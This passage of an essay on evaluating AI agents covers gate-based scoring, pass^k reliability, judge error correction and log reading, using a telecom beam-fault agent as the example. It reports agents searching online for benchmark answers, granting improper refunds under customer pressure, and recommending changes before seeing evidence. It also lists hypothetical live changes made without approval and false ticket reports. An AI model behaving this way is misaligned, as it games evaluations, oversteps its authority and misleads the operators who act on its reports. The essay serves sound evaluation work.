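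Giving the path more weight would help, but no fixed weight works for every task. In this example, the path needs about 65 percent of the weight before the sound run scores higher. In a ten-step procedure, skipping one vital check lowers SAS only to 0.9, so the path would need about 86 percent of the weight.

Process scores can also make up for one another, as they do in TelcoAgent-Bench's Blueprint Reliability Score (BRS). Its weights of 0.5 for exact matches, 0.3 for near matches (within one edit) and 0.2 for consistency follow from the published results:

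- Qwen-7B scored 0 on both kinds of match and 0.736 on consistency. Its BRS is 0.147, so the weight on consistency is 0.147/0.736 = 0.2.
- Llama-3-8B scored 0 on exact matches, 0.145 on near matches and 0.836 on consistency. Its BRS is 0.211, so the weight on near matches is (0.211 − 0.2 × 0.836)/0.145 = 0.3.
- The weights add up to 1, which leaves 0.5 for exact matches.

These weights reproduce all 16 published scores, in both languages, to within 0.001.

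All of Qwen-7B's points came from consistency, so its score rose to 0.171 in Arabic, where its runs were even more alike but still never came near the gold path. An agent that repeated run B every time would score 0.2, more than Qwen-2.5-7B's 0.189, although Qwen-2.5-7B followed the gold path in about 5 percent of its runs. An agent that repeated run C every time would never look at the coverage. Because run C is one edit from the gold path, that agent would still score 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, more than the 0.468 scored by the best of the eight models.

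### Gates in current practice

If a requirement is a gate, no other score can make up for failing it. Cao and colleagues criticise existing frameworks for treating all metrics as "compensable", and the six checks they use to calculate their corrupt-success figures are all gates.

Salesforce uses the same design in CRMAgentBench, its test of agents on customer-management tasks. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes the grading as all-or-nothing: an agent passes only if it makes the right calls in the right order, leaves the right end state, takes no forbidden action, and changes nothing else. One marketing task doesn't give the campaign's ID, so the agent must find it before looking up the campaign's returns. The grader checks both the ID and the order of the calls. The strongest model passed 96 percent of the easy tasks and 66 percent of the hard ones.

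ADK, Google's agent toolkit, lets developers set a separate threshold for each metric. Its documentation gives example thresholds of 1.0 for the tool trajectory and 0.8 for word overlap with the reference reply. Google's tutorial uses 0.8 and 0.5, and its printed results mark each metric as passed or failed. With separate thresholds, perfect tool calls can't make up for a low text score, which isn't always desirable. The tutorial's sample reply reported a correct refund but scored only 0.56 for word overlap, so it passed at 0.5 but would have failed at 0.8.

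ADK scores the tool calls in each exchange with the user as either 0 or 1 and then averages the scores, so the tutorial's description of its 0.8 threshold as an 80 percent match is easy to misread. If there is only one exchange, the agent needs a perfect match to pass, but if there are five, it can get the tool calls in one completely wrong, perhaps by paying a refund before checking eligibility, and still pass. Averaging before applying the threshold has the same problem as a weighted sum, because successes can offset a failure. For actions that move money or change a network, the threshold should be 1.0.

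Gates can be combined with partial credit. Anthropic describes scoring as weighted, binary or a hybrid of the two. In a sensible hybrid, gates determine whether a run passed, and graded scores show how far a failed run got.

### What gates cost

A gate gives unreliable results when its rule is faulty. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Nine tasks had expected actions that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had a database or grading error. Thirteen models had an average success rate of 20.8 percent when a task counted only if the agent passed it five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average to 40.0 percent.

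Those two averages imply that the models passed the faulty tasks five times out of five only 1.6 percent of the time (the mean of 1.6 and 40.0 is 20.8). An evaluator who trusted the benchmark would have blamed the agents for those failures. However, the correction may have missed faulty tasks that agents pass too easily, because Kirgis and colleagues developed their criteria by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed.

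Anthropic gives similar examples. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the reference answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95 percent after the benchmark was corrected and the model was run with a less restrictive agent set-up. In another benchmark, the instructions for some tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader only passed scores above it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

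Small error rates also add up. Suppose a run must pass six gates, and each independently rejects 2 percent of sound runs. Together they reject about 11 percent. An agent that never made a mistake would then pass four attempts in a row only 62 percent of the time. If each gate rejected 5 percent of sound runs, the figure would be 29 percent. An evaluator should therefore add a gate only for something that would make a run unacceptable, and should test the gate on runs known to be good.

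### Grading breaches by severity

A binary gate gives the same result for a needless apology and a wrongful charge, if the rules forbid both. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, weight violations by severity instead, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A run with several violations takes the weight of the worst. Their safety score is

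$$R_{Saf} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

This measures expected harm, which is useful for following an agent over time, but because it is an average, it can give the same score to agents with very different failures. An agent with minor violations in 20 percent of its runs scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95. An agent with grave violations in 5 percent of its runs also scores 0.95. Few airlines would consider these agents equally safe if the minor violations were misquoted baggage allowances and the grave ones were charges for flights that nobody booked.

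Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would look good on average. Instead, they treat safety as a hard constraint, which any decline violates.

An evaluator can apply the same idea within the safety score by giving each level of severity its own consequence. For the beam-misalignment agent, the levels might be:

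| Severity | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | Changes a live setting without approval, or reports a ticket that does not exist | The run fails, and one confirmed case blocks release until engineers find the cause |
| Medium | Recommends a change without having seen the coverage | The run fails |
| Low | Runs a traffic forecast that nobody needed | The run passes, and the evaluator limits how often this may happen |

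The levels depend on what happens after the run. If software applied the agent's recommendations automatically, a recommendation without evidence would belong in the top row.

### Reliability over repeated runs

A single success shows that an agent can do a task. Reliability is about how often it will. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *k* attempts

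$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 42 percent chance of succeeding in all three.

Pass@k is useful when someone can try several results and keep the one that works, as a programmer might with code. It is a poor measure for refunds or phone network changes, because each attempt affects a real customer.

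An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. An agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 75 percent, but its pass^3 is 0.75 instead of 0.42. An operator could use that agent safely by keeping it away from the tasks it fails. The evaluator therefore has to repeat each task and calculate pass^k task by task. With *c* successes in *n* runs of a task, the unbiased estimate is

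$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Nine successes in ten runs give a pass^3 estimate of 84/120 = 0.70. Banerjee says an agent with this record has about a one-in-three chance of ten straight successes (0.9^10). The unbiased estimate of pass^10 from the same ten runs is 0, because one of them failed. Estimates for large *k* need many more than *k* runs.

Testing models only once per task can also produce the wrong ranking. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Simulated single-run evaluations misranked the models 29.3 percent of the time. The models' true scores ranged from 72 to 82 percent, and scores are often about this close when someone is choosing between leading models.

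The definition of a pass matters as much as the number of runs. Counting corrupt successes as failures more than halved GPT-5's pass^4 on retail tasks.

### Why a consistent agent can be consistently wrong

Evaluators can also measure whether an agent takes the same path each time, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Yagubyan measured the similarity between tool sequences as 1 minus the dispersion, the same formula as TelcoAgent-Bench's consistency measure.

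The agents' tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, and their tool arguments averaged 0.69. Their final replies matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time, so a test that requires the same reply twice would nearly always fail. Models were correct in 90.2 percent of runs on tasks where their tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90, compared with 61.2 percent where the similarity was lower.

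Part of that difference arises because Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it included every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skipped one would look both inconsistent and incorrect. Yagubyan also found that variation in the arguments did not predict failure, but most of that variation was in things like search terms and message wording, so the finding may not hold for an argument such as a cell number.

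Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary more in the order. An agent that looks before it recommends in one test might therefore do the reverse in the next. Repeating the task makes the evaluator more likely to see the faulty order.

Consistency is still no substitute for correctness. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, while an agent that succeeds three times in four gets 0.25. They designed the score to measure consistency separately from ability, so it will mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of quality.

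In Mehta's results, a model was right 82 to 87 percent of the time when it used at most two different action sequences in ten runs, and 41 to 65 percent of the time when it used four or more. But 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude was more consistent and made fewer errors, but repeating its runs was less likely to expose the errors it did make.

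Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to between 87 and 88 percent for three of the models, but left roughly four in ten questions unanswered. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy only from 72.2 to 73.4 percent. Taking the majority answer gained at most two points for any model. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps that commit the agent to a wrong path, since a vote can't correct an error that most of the runs share.

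Mehta judged that about 30 percent of the consistent answers the grader marked wrong on the hardest questions were actually right. For example, the grader rejected "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had "Pasek & Paul".

### When the judge is wrong about some agents more than others

Many process checks rely on a language model as judge, and every judge makes mistakes. A common remedy is to measure its error rates once, on runs that experts have labelled, and use them to correct each agent's score. If the judge passes a share *p* of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate is

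$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Here *s* is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and *t* is the share of bad runs that it rejects. With *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, if the judge passes 62 percent of an agent's runs, the corrected rate is 0.42/0.7 = 60 percent.

The formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every agent. Suppose another agent also succeeds 60 percent of the time but takes longer routes, and the judge recognises only half of its successful runs. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38 percent of its runs, from which the formula estimates a success rate of 26 percent, 34 points below the estimate for the first agent, which is equally good.

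*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest. The analysis does not show that length caused the drop, since long runs may also involve harder tasks.

Calling the judge several times and taking the majority verdict could increase errors. If a judge has a 36 percent chance of recognising each successful long run, the majority of five independent calls will recognise only 25 percent of them.

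Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the runs being evaluated. In simulations with four agents, using the same error rates to correct every agent's results never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. In another set of simulations, human labels on a random 12 percent of runs kept the average error in the estimated success rate at about two percentage points. Most of the data are artificial, and the method assumes that the human labels are correct.

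Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 runs, and an expert checks a random 100 of them. In that sample, the judge passed 12 bad runs and failed 2 good ones, so it counted 10 successes too many. Scaled up to 1,000 runs, that is 100 too many, so the corrected success rate is 70 percent, give or take about seven points. The correction works even if the judge does worse on long runs, because the sample comes from the same agent's runs and includes long ones in about the same proportion.

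The evaluator should decide in advance when to stop checking. Ameur and colleagues simulated recalculating an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval after each of 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 percent of simulations. Intervals designed for repeated checks fixed this, but they were wider.

### The case for reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators must also examine the logs, meaning the agent's instructions, its trajectory, and the grader's decisions. A benchmark score supports a decision to deploy only if it reflects what the agent can do, that ability carries over to real use, and the agent does no serious harm along the way. Evaluators cannot tell from a pass or fail whether any of these conditions holds.

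In 13 of the sound airline tasks in their τ-bench study, the simulated customer presses the agent to break policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline choosing between them on pass^5 would have missed this difference, and real customers may press harder than simulated ones.

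Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report problems from 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Some agents searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the task, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. Only after paying for the runs did the researchers learn from the logs that a data leak in one agent set-up had invalidated its customer-service results.

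One objection is that results are what matter, so an agent deserves credit for finding an unexpected shortcut. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. Their reply is convincing when the shortcut is an answer key, because real network faults don't have one. It is less convincing when the agent has found a shorter diagnosis that would work just as well in a live network. An evaluator has to read the log to know which of these happened.

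A more practical objection is that language models will do most of the reading, which brings back the problem of judge error. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely costs less than many more runs. The poor results on long runs are a reason for caution, but the recommended method includes testing the judge's labels against human labels on logs not used to write its instructions.

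The evaluator also needs to know what the analysis is for, which is the starting point of *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). An evaluator looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, can tolerate false alarms because a person can check each one, but can't tolerate missed cases. To estimate how often agents take a shortcut, the evaluator has to control both kinds of error. It also matters whether the shortcut occurs in successful runs, because a shortcut that occurs only in failed runs can't have inflated the score.

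### A protocol for the beam-misalignment agent

Suppose an operator wants to use an agent to handle misaligned beams. The agent may open tickets and recommend changes, and engineers decide whether to apply those changes. TelcoAgent-Bench has no end state, so the operator first needs tools that return realistic results and a test copy of the ticket system.

The evaluator should test the checks on runs A to E before using them on the agent. Runs B, C and D should fail because of the errors they contain, while runs A and E should pass every check. Run E retrieves the performance figures and then does everything in run A, so if it fails, a rule is too strict.

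Each test then checks the end state first. To pass this check, a run must leave a recommendation and one open ticket for the right cell, with no change to the live settings. Runs A, B and C pass, and run D fails because its agent did nothing.

The next gates apply to tool calls. The agent must have recommended a change and created a ticket, and it must have seen a coverage map of the same cell before recommending anything. Runs B and C fail the coverage-map precondition, and run D fails the required steps.

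The evaluator also compares the summary's claims with the trajectory. A program can check whether the agent made the recommendation and created the ticket, and a language model can check whether the map shows the misalignment that the summary describes. ADK has such a check, which labels each sentence of a reply as supported, unsupported, contradictory, disputed or not applicable. With its example threshold of 0.8, a five-sentence report with one false sentence would pass, but a report that engineers will act on should contain none.

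| Run | End state | Required steps | Map before recommendation | Claims in the summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | All supported | Success |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | All supported | Failure, medium severity |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Diagnosis unsupported | Failure, medium severity |
| D | Fail | Fail | Not applicable | Diagnosis unsupported, recommendation and ticket false | Failure, high severity |

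(The table assumes that the maps in runs A and B did show a misaligned beam.)

Run B shows why the precondition gate is necessary. Its agent made the recommendation before it had the evidence, but only the order of the calls reveals this. The agent had drawn the map by the time it wrote the summary, so everything in the summary was true, and the end state was also correct.

Only one of the four runs succeeded, but if their shared summary had a similarity of 0.85 to the gold summary, averaging that score with SAS would give the runs a mean of 0.72. The evaluator can still report the 0.85, but only beside the scores of a shuffled gold summary and a report written without tools, and should not use it to judge reliability.

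The operator then repeats the test, starting each run from a fresh copy of the system. Some runs should use the same message, to measure how much the agent varies on its own, and others should use different cells and measurements. TelcoAgent-Bench has 30 samples per blueprint. With that many runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, even if every run succeeds. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure. The operator should report pass^k for each type of fault, and use consistency between runs to help with debugging but not count it toward the score.

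Finally, someone who knows the network reads a random sample of runs, including some that passed every check. They may find valid approaches that the rules wrongly reject, or errors that no rule covers. If every run of a task fails, they check the task itself first. Anthropic says this usually means the task is broken when the agent uses a leading model.

### When an outcome check is enough

Some agents can be judged by outcome alone. Suppose an agent's only job is to copy a cell's settings into a backup file, and it works in an isolated environment where it can't change anything else. The evaluator can restore the backup and compare the settings. If they match every time, it doesn't matter which tools the agent used or in what order.

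An outcome check is enough when it covers everything the operator cares about, no rule governs the steps, nothing the agent does along the way can cause harm, and the agent can't pass by guessing or doing nothing. The backup task meets all four conditions. The beam task fails at least two, because a rule requires evidence before a recommendation and the agent can guess the recommendation.

The requirements can be looser when a person reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90 percent success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. A recommendation made too early does little harm if an engineer looks at the coverage map before approving each beam change, but an engineer who reads only the summary can't tell run B from run A.
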